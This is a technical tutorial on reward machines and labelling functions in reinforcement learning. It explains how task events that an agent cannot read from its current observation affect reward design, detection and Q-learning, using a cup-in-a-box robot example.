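# Task events that cannot be read from the current observation

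## Reward machines, labelling functions and what an agent observes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward machine specifies what earns reward, using a small finite automaton, which is a set of states and transitions between them. The machine changes state when certain events happen around the agent, such as "the robot picks up the cup", and gives reward on some of those changes. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and co-workers proposed the idea in 2018. It suits tasks with several stages, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it, where the same action should earn reward at some times but not others.

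All of this works only if something detects the events. The agent's sensors pick up some events as they happen but miss others. A closed box looks the same from outside whether or not there is a cup in it, and a photograph of an intact cup on a table doesn't show whether the cup fell on the floor a minute ago.

### States, observations and histories

At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which describes everything that affects what happens next, such as where each object is, how it moves and which objects are inside others. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A good policy has a high expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

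At each step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its sensors, which may not show it the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. A view of a door could fit many different places, each requiring a different action. If the observation always equals the state, the environment is fully observable, and the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the observation can leave out part of the state, the environment is partially observable, and the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which has a set $O$ of possible observations and a probability $\omega(o \mid s)$ of getting observation $o$ in state $s$.

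A state is Markov if it determines the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of the past. Observations generally are not Markov, so an agent in a partly observable environment can benefit from using its history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is everything it has observed and done so far.

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example called the cookie domain. Three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in either the green room or the blue room. Suppose the agent presses the button, finds the green room empty and steps back into the hallway. The hallway looks the same as it did before, but the history now implies that the cookie is in the blue room.

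### A reward machine, and a run through one

A reward machine is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, P, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$ with these parts:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states.
- $u_0$ is the machine state in which every run begins.
- $P$ is a finite set of propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the task, such as "the robot holds the cup". When what matters is that a proposition becomes true at some step, the usual word is "event".
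- $\delta_u : U \times 2^P \to U$ is the transition function. The symbol $2^P$ stands for the set of all subsets of $P$. The machine receives one subset per step, containing the propositions that hold, and treats all the others as false.
- $\delta_r : U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward function, which gives a number for each machine state and each subset.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a *simple* reward machine. In the paper's general version, the machine outputs a reward function over environment states and actions at each step, rather than a single number. Many papers also define an accepting state $u_A$ for success and a rejecting state $u_R$ for unrecoverable failure, and a run ends when it reaches either one.

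The reward machine receives information about the environment only through a labelling function, which specifies the propositions that hold at each step.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, trace a run in a toy office, a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office. In $u_0$ it has no coffee. The proposition *coffee* moves the machine to $u_1$, and from there *office* moves it to $u_A$ with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the run in failure. On any other input the machine stays where it is and gives 0. The agent starts in cell (4,6) and goes left, right, down, down:

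| Step | Cell | Propositions that hold | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4,6) | none | $u_0$ stays $u_0$ | 0 |
| 1 | (3,6) | *coffee* | $u_0$ to $u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | (4,6) | none | $u_1$ stays $u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | (4,5) | none | $u_1$ stays $u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | (4,4) | *office* | $u_1$ to $u_A$ | 1 |

### How the past drops out of the reward

The agent stands in the same cell at steps 0 and 2, and here the cell is the entire environment state. Going down twice from step 2 earns 1, but going down twice from step 0 would have taken the agent to the same office by the same route and earned nothing. No function of cells and actions can give both results, so the reward depends on the past, which makes it non-Markovian.

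Now put the machine state next to the environment state and treat the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ as the state. Say the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and lands in $s'$. The labelling function $L$ turns that transition into a set of propositions, $L(s,a,s')$. The next machine state is $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$ and the reward is $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$. Nothing older than $s$ and $u$ appears in either expression. The pairs therefore form an ordinary MDP, with transition probabilities

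$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

until the run ends. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in this larger MDP as in the original task, so standard learning algorithms apply to it unchanged. In the office, cell (4,6) without coffee and cell (4,6) with coffee are now two different states, and the puzzle about steps 0 and 2 is gone. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) puts the intuition well: the machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward an ordinary one again.

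A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can tell histories apart only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. For example, it can treat a robot's third drop as a failure, but it can't reward the robot for having visited two rooms equally often when the number of visits is unbounded.

The argument also requires a policy that has access to both $s$ and $u$. A robot with a camera doesn't have access to $s$. Whether it has access to $u$ depends on who computes the labels and from what data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) states the usual assumption that the agent sees the machine state because a monitor tracks it over observable propositions. This assumption depends heavily on the propositions being observable.

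### Labels from states, labels from observations

There are two main forms of labelling function in the literature:

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^P \qquad \text{and} \qquad L : O \times A \times O \to 2^P$$

One form of labelling function takes the environment's state before and after an action. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues use this form, as do Parac, Nodari and colleagues. Another form takes only the observations before and after the action, and Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues use it for the cookie domain. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) give both forms in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* and distinguish them with a subscript. Some papers use shorter versions that take a single state or a single observation.

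Labelling functions defined over states and over observations are equivalent in a fully observable environment, which may be why papers can be loose about the choice, but they differ under partial observability. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model writes the reward machine and the labelling code, defines the labelling function over states and actions in the text, but a figure caption describes it as evaluating observations.

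If the labelling function takes states as input, any fact about the world can be a proposition. In *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) define propositions over hidden states, while the agent's history contains only actions and observations. The agent can therefore have a goal whose achievement it never observes. Computing the labels requires access to the state. A simulator provides this, but Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that image-based and real-world settings may not.

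If labels are computed from observations, anything with the agent's sensors can compute them, but the propositions can cover only what the agent can currently observe. The cookie domain has a proposition for the agent being in the same room as a cookie, but none for there being a cookie in the green room. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) train agents that see a 5 by 5 patch of grid in front of them, and the proposition for one object being next to another requires both to be within the agent's visual field. If an agent puts a key beside a ball and turns around, the proposition becomes false though neither object has moved. This definition suits the paper's purposes, but it isn't what most people would mean by "the key is next to the ball".

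A label computed from the state and given to the agent acts as an extra sensor. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that giving the agent the true labels during a task can change optimal behaviour in a POMDP, but not in an MDP, where the agent already sees the states that determine the labels. For example, a robot that is told "the cup is in the box" after closing the lid can stop, while a robot that is told nothing may do better to open the lid and look. The machine state can leak information in the same way, since it is computed from the labels. A policy trained with state-based labels may therefore come to rely on a signal that no real robot will receive.

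Li and colleagues use the true labelling function, which is defined over states, to determine the reward during training. The agent cannot query this function, so it relies on a model that maps its history to a guess about the task. Parac, Ardon and colleagues similarly define labels over states, but they have a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text) label the images, and they treat its output as noisy.

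The labelling function over states defines what each proposition means. A detector is the code, sensor or classifier used in practice to determine whether one proposition is true, and it can be wrong. A proposition is readable if the current observation alone determines whether it is true. A detector for a readable proposition could always be right using only that observation.

### The cup, the box and the lid

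Suppose a robot arm with a forward-facing camera and a sensor in its gripper must put a cup in a box, close the lid and never drop the cup. The environment's state includes the position and motion of the arm, the cup, the box and the lid. An observation is one camera image plus one gripper reading, which measures how far apart the fingers are. If the fingers close but stop before they meet, something is between them, but the reading doesn't identify the object.

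Four propositions are enough:

- *holding*: the gripper holds the cup.
- *in-box*: the cup is inside the box.
- *lid-closed*: the lid is shut.
- *drop*: at this step the cup leaves the gripper with nothing under it. Setting it down on the table is no drop. Letting go of it above the floor of the box is.

The machine has four states. It starts in $u_0$, with the cup on the table and the lid open. It moves to $u_1$ when *in-box* holds and *holding* does not, meaning that the robot has released the cup inside the box. From $u_1$, *in-box* together with *lid-closed* leads to the accepting state $u_A$ and a reward of 1. If the robot takes the cup out, the machine goes back to $u_0$. A *drop* in either state leads to the rejecting state $u_R$ with no reward, whatever else holds at that step. In every other case the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

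A clean run produces the sets {*holding*}, {*holding*, *in-box*}, {*in-box*}, {*in-box*, *lid-closed*}, and the machine passes through $u_1$ to $u_A$. If the cup slips on the way, lands unbroken and still ends up in the closed box, the final arrangement of cup, box and lid can be exactly the same as in the clean run. Only the machine state then differs between the two runs.

If the labels are correct, $u_1$ is not strictly necessary, because a machine without it would give the same reward at the same step. But $u_1$ marks progress, and it records that the cup went in, which the camera cannot show once the lid hides the cup.

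LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, includes a similar task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing it. *WorldFailBench* (2026) lists the success condition as the mug being inside the heating region with the door closed. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) had six frontier AI models steer the simulated arm directly. The models received two camera images and twelve numbers about the arm and gripper, but not the positions of objects. A checker with access to the simulator's state tested for success after every control step and ended the episode as soon as the test passed. A model could also declare the task done, but every such declaration was wrong by construction, because the checker would already have ended a successful episode. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task done when a ketchup bottle was in the basket and the can of alphabet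 soup was still on the table.

LIBERO's checker uses only the current state, so a mug that falls and gets picked up again still counts. The clause about never dropping the cup is an addition, but it too has a precedent. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) fails a robot's picking skill if the object slides more than 9 cm from the gripper while the holding indicator is on. The robot observes depth images and whether the gripper is holding anything, but not that distance. The indicator alone can't reveal the failure because it still reads "holding" when the failure occurs.

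## When a proposition can be read from an observation, and when it cannot

Propositions differ in how much evidence it takes to settle them. A video of the last minute can show whether a cup fell, even when a photograph taken afterwards can't. But the video can't show whether someone took the cup out of a closed box while the robot was in another room.

### Four grades

A run up to step $t$ consists of all the states, observations and actions so far. It has to include the past because "the cup was never dropped" is a statement about the past. A run is reachable if it has a positive probability when the agent takes the actions in it. A proposition $\varphi$ then has one of four grades:

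- $\varphi$ is *readable* if any two reachable runs that end in the same observation agree on whether $\varphi$ is true.
- $\varphi$ is *recoverable* from the history if it is not readable, but any two reachable runs with the same history agree on it.
- $\varphi$ is *hidden with evidence* if two reachable runs have the same history and disagree on it, but some observations make it more or less probable.
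- $\varphi$ is *hidden without evidence* if two reachable runs have the same history and disagree on it, and no observation ever changes its probability.

The exact condition for having no evidence is that, for every reachable history $h_t$,

$$P(\varphi \mid h_t) = P(\varphi \mid a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}),$$

where the right-hand side is the probability of $\varphi$ if the agent carries out the same actions blindfolded. "The cup was made on a Tuesday" meets this condition if Tuesday's cups look and behave like all the others.

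By definition, a proposition is not readable if and only if two reachable situations give the same observation but differ in whether the proposition is true. If such a pair exists, a detector that receives only the current observation must give the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. If no such pair exists, each observation determines the truth value, and a table of these values is a perfect detector. The same argument with histories in place of observations shows when a proposition is hidden. In either case, one pair is enough for a proof, and there are procedures that search for one.

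Researchers in several fields use versions of this criterion. In *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, Huang and van der Meyden (2016) call a proposition local to an agent if it has the same truth value in any two states that give the agent the same observation. Their definition covers every state of the environment, including those the agent cannot reach. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) require observations to reveal the state only on reachable runs, and they note that more practical settings meet this weaker condition. For whole tasks, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010), in *Randomness for Free*, call a player's objective visible if any two infinite plays that look the same to the player either both satisfy it or both fail it.

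A proposition's grade describes the worst reachable case, so the agent may know more at a given moment. In the cookie domain, "there is a cookie in the green room" is graded hidden because, right after pressing the button, the agent cannot tell from the history whether it is true. Once the agent has looked into either room, the history is enough to determine the answer.

Recoverable propositions also differ in how much history they need. One camera image may show where a robot is but not how fast it is moving, while a few recent images show both. Efroni and colleagues study environments in which the last $m$ observations and the actions between them determine the state. They prove that some of these environments with $A$ possible actions require a number of training samples that grows as $A^m$. "Never dropped" isn't recoverable from any window of fixed length, because the drop may have happened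 before the window begins.

### The cup, case by case

*Holding* is readable if the camera always has the gripper in view, because the image and the finger gap together show whether the gripper holds the cup. If the arm can also reach behind the box, where the camera can't see, and a can there is as wide as the cup, *holding* is no longer readable, because gripping the can gives the same image and finger gap as gripping the cup. It may still be recoverable if the robot saw which object it picked up. Without the can, and with nothing else of that width within reach, *holding* is readable even behind the box.

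"Never dropped" depends on what a drop leaves behind. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run, describes four small systems in which an error occurs that the observer can't see directly. The observer does see two signals, $p$ and $r$. With "drop" in place of "error", the four systems are:

| What a drop leaves behind | What the robot observes | When the robot can know of the drop |
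|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $p$ at every step, drop or no drop | Never |
| One odd observation | $p$ at every step, except for a blank at the drop | At once, and afterwards from memory |
| A lasting sign after a fixed delay | $p$ until one step after the drop, then $r$ for ever | Two steps after the drop |
| A lasting sign after an unpredictable delay | $p$ for any number of steps after the drop, then $r$ for ever | Eventually, with no upper limit on the wait |

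When the robot drops a cup in full view of the camera, only the frame with the cup in mid-air shows the drop. Once the robot has picked the cup up again, the later frames look like those of a clean run. Whether "never dropped" is true can then be recovered from the observation history, but not read from the current observation. Bollig assumes that the observer registers every step, including blank ones. A recorder that stored only the non-blank signals would have no record of this drop.

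If the cup can fall out of view, the robot's observations may not show whether it was dropped. The fingers open in the same way when the robot sets the cup down and when it lets go ten centimetres too high. The robot can work out the hand's height from its past actions if the arm moves exactly as commanded. But if the arm sometimes stalls, the robot can't work out the height, so "never dropped" is hidden.

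Suppose instead that every drop leaves a crack that shows in every later image. A detector can then read "never dropped" from the current image by checking for a crack. This fails if some cups survive a fall intact or if hot water can also crack them, because a cup that fell can then look the same as one that didn't. The cup also has to start out whole, and nobody may replace it.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of records of this sort. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that another observation came earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark it, so whenever she sees the fold, she must have seen the page unfolded before. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing any information about the next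 observation. They also trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid. An agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the floor collected more reward than an agent with 64 weights that couldn't.

An artifact guarantees that an event happened, but its absence doesn't necessarily guarantee that the event didn't happen. A crack may guarantee an earlier drop, for example, but a smooth surface rules one out only if every drop leaves a crack. Whether a drop happened can be read from the observation only when both guarantees hold. Martin and colleagues show that adding noise to the observations can remove an artifact's guarantee, so that the present observation only makes the past one likely.

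Once the lid is shut, the robot can't read *in-box* from its current observation of the box. It can still recover *in-box* from earlier observations if it saw the cup go in and the cup can't leave without the lid opening in front of the camera.

It becomes hidden as soon as someone may have opened the box unseen, though there may still be evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone took the cup while the robot was away. A person who takes the cup leaves the box in a slightly different place 80% of the time, and otherwise the box shifts 5% of the time. If the robot comes back and finds that the box has moved, the probability that the cup is gone is

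$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64.$$

If the box hasn't moved, the probability is about 0.02. If visitors disturb the box no more often than it moves by chance, its position provides no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.1 until the robot opens the lid.

### Sensors, behaviour and assumptions

The sentence "the cup is in the box" was the same in all these cases, but its grade changed, so the wording alone does not determine the grade.

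Sensors are the most obvious influence on whether a proposition can be read. A noiseless sensor sorts the states of the world into groups, one for each reading, and *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) uses these groups to compare sensors. If one sensor's groups subdivide another's, the finer sensor can simulate the coarser one. A proposition about the current state is readable if no group contains both a state where it is true and a state where it is false. Adding a sensor can only split groups, so it can make a proposition readable but can't make a readable one unreadable. A scale under the box would make *in-box* readable, provided that nothing else that can get into the box weighs the same as the cup.

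The agent's behaviour matters because it determines which situations the agent can reach. Li and colleagues built a simulated road with a traffic light, where the agent has a forward-facing camera and can drive in reverse. An agent that enters the intersection forwards sees the colour of the light, but one that backs in doesn't and can't be sure whether it ran a red light. A detector tested only on data from forward driving may look perfect and then fail once the agent learns to reverse.

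The remaining factor is what the designer assumes about the world. A monitor built without assumptions has to allow for any event at any step, so it can never confirm or rule out an event it can't see. Bollig notes that classical runtime monitoring corresponds to this case. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) gives the monitor a model of how the system behaves over time. In its experiments, this led to earlier verdicts and let the monitor judge some properties that involve unobservable events.

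The grades are sensitive to these assumptions. If a visitor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of opening the box, *in-box* changes from recoverable to hidden. Taken literally, this would make nearly every fact about a physical robot's surroundings hidden. In practice, the designer has to decide which runs to count as possible before assigning grades, and a poor decision makes the grades unreliable.

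### Noise, vague wording and rewards that depend on the past

When people call a proposition hard to detect, they may also mean that the sensor is noisy. Zhang and Shell (2021), in *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred*, separate noise from conflation. For each reading, they collect the states that could have produced it. A large set means that many states can produce the same reading, which is conflation, while overlapping sets mean that one state can produce several readings, which is noise. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) likewise starts with sensors that map many states to one reading, which it describes as far more common than perfect ones, and then adds random disturbance.

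With a noisy sensor, the same observation can also occur whether a proposition is true or false. Huang and van der Meyden describe a robot on a track with positions 0 to 10 that must stop once it knows it has reached position 2 or beyond. With an exact position sensor, it stops at a reading of 2. If the sensor can be off by one, positions 1 and 2 can both give a reading of 2, so the robot waits for a reading of 3 and may not stop until position 4.

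The remedies differ, however. A robot that stands still can average out errors that are independent from one reading to the next, but a thousand sharp images of a closed lid contain no more information about the cup than one does. An agent that treats each of those images as new evidence becomes confident without justification, as some of Li and colleagues' agents did. Parac and colleagues study noisy labels in a setting where the agent observes the full state, so a wrong label there is purely a detection error.

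Vague wording is a different problem, and no sensor can solve it. If the robot's fingers have closed around a cup that still stands on the table, two people with access to the simulator's entire state could disagree about whether the robot is holding it. They need a definition, such as "the fingers touch the cup and nothing else supports it", before it makes sense to ask whether the robot can read the proposition from its observation.

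A reward can depend on the past even when every proposition is readable, though past-dependent rewards and unreadable propositions are easy to confuse because both involve memory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, a miner who reaches the marketplace earns 1 after finding gold and 1.1 after finding platinum. The reward depends on the past, but each event may be readable when it occurs. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) computes its labels from observations, which guarantees that the events are readable. In its example, an agent earns a reward for sitting on a sofa after visiting the toilet. Conversely, a reward of 1 for every step the cup spends in the closed box depends only on the current state, but the robot can't read from its observation whether the cup is in the box.

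### Which tasks can be stated at all

The same criterion applies to whole tasks, and there it limits what a designer can ask for. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, describe a robot's life as an infinite trace of states, actions and observations, $(x_1, u_1, y_1, x_2, u_2, y_2, \ldots)$. A task is a set $T$ of traces, the ones that count as success. A condenser $c$ is a function that discards part of each trace, and $T$ is well-posed under $c$ if

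$$c^{-1}(c(T)) = T.$$

In words, no failed trace looks like a successful one after condensing.

They compare three condensers. The first keeps only the states, the second keeps only the actions and observations, and the third keeps the set of states the robot could be in, given what it has done and observed. To update this set, the robot takes every state it could have reached from the old set with its latest action and drops those that don't fit the new observation.

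Sakçak and colleagues write tasks as formulas in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "always". The atomic propositions refer to the states, to the actions and observations, or to the sets of possible states. If a task isn't well-posed under the matching condenser, no formula over those propositions can express it. Adding states to a reward machine wouldn't help either, since two runs with the same labels get the same rewards.

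One of their examples is a corridor of ten cells. The robot can start in any cell and has no sensors. Its actions are Left and Right, and at a wall it stays where it is. The task is to visit cell 1 at some point. Over states this is easy to write: eventually $x_1$, where $x_1$ means that the robot is in cell 1. Now let the robot go Right for ever, starting either in cell 1 or in cell 2:

| Right moves so far | Started in cell 1 | Started in cell 2 | Cells possible from the robot's data |
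|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 to 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 to 10 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 and 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The robot that started in cell 1 has done the task and the other never will. Their actions are identical, there are no observations, and the sets of possible cells match at every step. The task therefore can't be stated in terms of actions and observations, or in terms of the possible cells. Sakçak and colleagues say this confusion arises whenever the Left moves never outnumber the Right moves. That is too broad, because Right moves against the wall have no effect. For example, a robot that starts in cell 2 and makes twenty Right moves and then nine Left moves reaches cell 1. The result still holds, because it needs only one confusing pair.

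A task that can't be stated in these terms may still be easy to do. For example, nine Left moves bring the robot to cell 1 from any cell. A designer could instead require that the robot eventually *knows* it is in cell 1, which can be stated over the possible cells. This task is stricter, because the robot that started in cell 1 and went Right fails it even though it was in cell 1.

There are also tasks that can be stated over observations but not over states. Give the corridor robot a sensor that reports its cell number with a random sign, and let the task be to receive a negative reading at some point. The same path through the corridor can produce one or not, so the states don't settle it. Leaving out tasks that can't be stated in any of the three vocabularies, there are seven combinations. Sakçak and colleagues conclude that four of them can occur:

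| Over states | Over actions and observations | Over sets of possible states | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | occurs: keep returning to a goal that a sensor detects |
| yes | no | no | occurs: visit cell 1 without sensors |
| no | yes | no | occurs: receive a negative reading |
| no | yes | yes | occurs: find out which side of a half-lit room the robot is on |
| yes | yes | no | ruled out |
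| yes | no | yes | ruled out |
| no | no | yes | ruled out |

A small example shows that "yes, yes, no" can occur. A switch starts either up or down, and a robot without sensors can flip it or leave it alone. The task is to flip it at the first step. This can be expressed over states, as a change in the switch's position at the first step, or over actions, as a flip at the first step. But no statement about the sets of possible positions can express it, because the set is {up, down} before and after either action. The paper's proof sketch relies on being able to combine the states of one trace with the actions of another and get a possible trace. That fails in this example because the switch can't stay in the same position when the robot flips it.

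The two remaining exclusions hold for reward machines but not for linear temporal logic. Actions and observations determine the set of possible states, so a larger reward machine can track that set. Linear temporal logic can't express whether a count is odd or even. Suppose the switch starts in the up position and the robot can also lock it. "The switch eventually locks in the up position" is a short formula over positions. Over actions, it means that the robot flips the switch an even number of times before locking it, which no formula in this logic can express.

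Sakçak and colleagues also point out that a formula looks the same whether its propositions describe the true state or the states the robot cannot rule out. If $x_1$ means that the robot *could* be in cell 1, a robot that starts in cell 7 without knowing it satisfies "eventually $x_1$" after one Left move, even though it is then in cell 6. *Seeing is Believing* (2025), a robot planning system that uses a vision-language model, gives such meanings different names. For an object and a container, it has the propositions Known_Inside, Unknown_Inside, BelieveTrue_Inside and BelieveFalse_Inside.

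## Conditions on the past: memory in the reward machine or in the detector

The robot's camera shows a drop only while it is happening. If the reward depends on whether the cup was ever dropped, something has to store at least one bit until the end of the run. The reward machine can store it by changing state when the cup is dropped, or the detector can store it and report the drop at every later step.

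### Two encodings of "never dropped"

In the cup machine, the event *drop* is true only at the step when the cup falls, and the machine records it by staying in $u_R$.

The alternative is a latch, a stored bit that turns on when an event is detected and stays on. The detector keeps a bit $m_t$ that starts at 0 and follows the rule

$$m_t = m_{t-1} \lor [\textit{drop} \text{ holds at step } t].$$

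Whenever the bit is 1, the detector reports the proposition *was-dropped*. The machine no longer needs $u_R$. It moves from $u_1$ to $u_A$, with a reward of 1, if *in-box* and *lid-closed* hold and *was-dropped* does not. Here are both versions on a run in which the cup slips and the robot recovers it:

| Step | What happens | *drop* | *was-dropped* | Machine with the event | Machine with the latch |
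|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot lifts the cup | no | no | $u_0$ | $u_0$ |
| 1 | The cup slips | yes | yes | $u_R$, run ends | $u_0$ |
| 2 | The robot picks it up again | no | yes | | $u_0$ |
| 3 | The robot releases it in the box | no | yes | | $u_1$ |
| 4 | The robot closes the lid | no | yes | | $u_1$, no reward |

Both versions give the same rewards. The latched version differs only in letting the robot continue after it has failed, and a transition to $u_R$ on *was-dropped* would remove that difference.

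To turn a latch into machine states, replace each machine state $u$ with two, $(u,0)$ and $(u,1)$, where the number is the value of the bit. The detector now reports only the momentary event. When the new machine is in $(u,b)$ and receives the set of propositions $\sigma$, it computes

$$b' = b \lor [\textit{drop} \in \sigma], \qquad \sigma' = \begin{cases} \sigma \cup \{\textit{was-dropped}\} & \text{if } b' = 1 \\ \sigma & \text{if } b' = 0 \end{cases}$$

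and then does what the old machine would have done with $\sigma'$. It moves to $(\delta_u(u,\sigma'), b')$ and gives the reward $\delta_r(u,\sigma')$. In the cup task, no reward can follow from $(u_0,1)$ or $(u_1,1)$, so the two can be merged into a single dead state. That leaves $u_0$, $u_1$, $u_A$ and the dead state, which is the original machine with $u_R$.

Conversely, we can move $u_R$ from the machine into the detector by replacing it with a bit that turns on whenever the machine would have entered $u_R$, and requiring that bit to be off for any transition that gives reward. This works because the machine never leaves $u_R$. Other machine states can also move into the detector, since $k$ of them fit into $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ stored bits, but those bits may have to turn off again. For example, the cup machine goes from $u_1$ back to $u_0$ if the robot takes the cup out, so a bit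 for "the cup is in" isn't a latch.

### Counting the cost

If the robot moves a cup, a plate and a bowl, three latches can record which of them it has dropped. A reward machine that records this in its own states must distinguish up to $2^3 = 8$ combinations. For a task with five stages, that means up to 40 machine states, compared with five machine states and three latches. With ten objects, there are up to 1,024 combinations to distinguish, compared with ten latches.

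How many combinations are really necessary depends on the reward:

- If any drop fails the task, two are enough: no drop yet, and some drop.
- If the robot earns 1 for each object it never dropped, the machine needs all eight. A second drop of the cup costs nothing while a first drop of the plate does, so a count of dropped objects isn't enough.
- If every dropped object shatters, nothing can fall twice, and the four counts from 0 to 3 are enough.

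Latches make the task shorter to describe, but they don't reduce the number of cases the policy has to handle. If the right action depends on which of three objects have fallen, there are eight cases for each environment state wherever the bits are stored, and a learner that keeps a table has the same number of entries to fill. A neural network may do better with three separate bits as input, because what it learns about a dropped cup can carry over to cases where the plate has fallen as well.

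### Who can see the memory

A policy for a reward machine normally receives the machine state as an input, but it doesn't receive a bit stored inside a detector unless someone adds that bit to its inputs.

Suppose a cup that has fallen must go on an inspection tray and any other cup must go in the box, with a reward of 1 for the right place. The cup falls in 30% of runs, and the fall leaves no mark. A policy that receives the bit $m$, which records whether the cup has fallen, can earn 1 every time. A policy that receives only the current camera image and a machine state that ignores drops must treat both cases alike, so it earns at most 0.7 on average. The pair $\langle s,u \rangle$ is no longer Markov because the reward also depends on $m$.

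Hiding the bit doesn't always matter. If a drop ends the run, the bit is 0 in every ongoing run, so it gives the policy no information. If the run continues after a drop but no further reward is possible, hiding the bit wastes the robot's time but doesn't reduce its reward.

Creus Castanver and colleagues trained a single agent on up to ten grid-world tasks at once. An agent that received the reward machine's rewards but no description of its current state struggled, while an agent that received both kept performing well. The description also identified the task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of remembering the past.

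The two versions also differ in how easily people can read them. In a diagram of the event version, an arrow labelled *drop* leads to failure, so the reader can see what a drop does. The latched version shows only the name *was-dropped*, and the reader has to check the detector's code to find out when the bit turns on and whether it resets. If the programmer forgets to clear it between runs, every run after the first drop fails. A reward machine avoids this bug because each run begins in $u_0$. But three well-named latches are easier to check than a diagram with 40 states.

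### Reusing one experience in every machine state

The strongest technical argument for momentary events comes from Q-learning for reward machines. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward the agent can still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a reward machine, the estimate also depends on the machine state, and the simplest method updates only the estimate for the machine state that the run was in.

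Toro Icarte and colleagues noticed that this wastes information. The learner has the machine's transition and reward functions, so it can work out what would have happened if the machine had been in any other state during the same step. For an experience $(s,a,s')$ with labels $\sigma = L(s,a,s')$, their method updates every machine state $\bar u$:

$$q_{\bar u}(s,a) \xleftarrow{\;\alpha\;} \delta_r(\bar u,\sigma) + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{\delta_u(\bar u,\sigma)}(s',a').$$

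The arrow means moving the left side a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the right side, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the update leads to a final machine state, the future term is zero.

If the agent in the toy office walks into the office before it has any coffee, ordinary Q-learning learns only that this step doesn't get coffee. The reward-machine version also updates its values for $u_1$, where the same step would have earned 1. By the time the agent finds the coffee machine, it already has some idea of how to reach the office. With tables, the method converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof works because the next environment state depends on $s$ and $a$ but not on the machine state, so the imagined experiences have the right probabilities.

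The labels also have to depend only on $s$, $a$ and $s'$, and a latch breaks this condition. Take the inspection-tray task again, but let a fallen cup on the tray earn only 0.2. The machine starts in $u_0$ and goes to $u_D$ after a drop. In one run the cup has already fallen, and the robot carries it safely to the left. The learner replays that step as if the machine had been in $u_0$:

| Label design | Labels at this step | Replay from $u_0$ goes to | Value the learner uses, ignoring discounting |
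|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary event | {*holding*} | $u_0$ | about 1 |
| Latch | {*holding*, *was-dropped*} | $u_D$ | about 0.2 |

With the latch, the learner wrongly learns that carrying an undamaged cup to the left makes it fall. The label came from an earlier step in a run with a different past, but the replay treated it as a consequence of this step. This error doesn't occur in Q-learning without replay, because during a real run, *was-dropped* appears in $u_0$ only when the cup falls.

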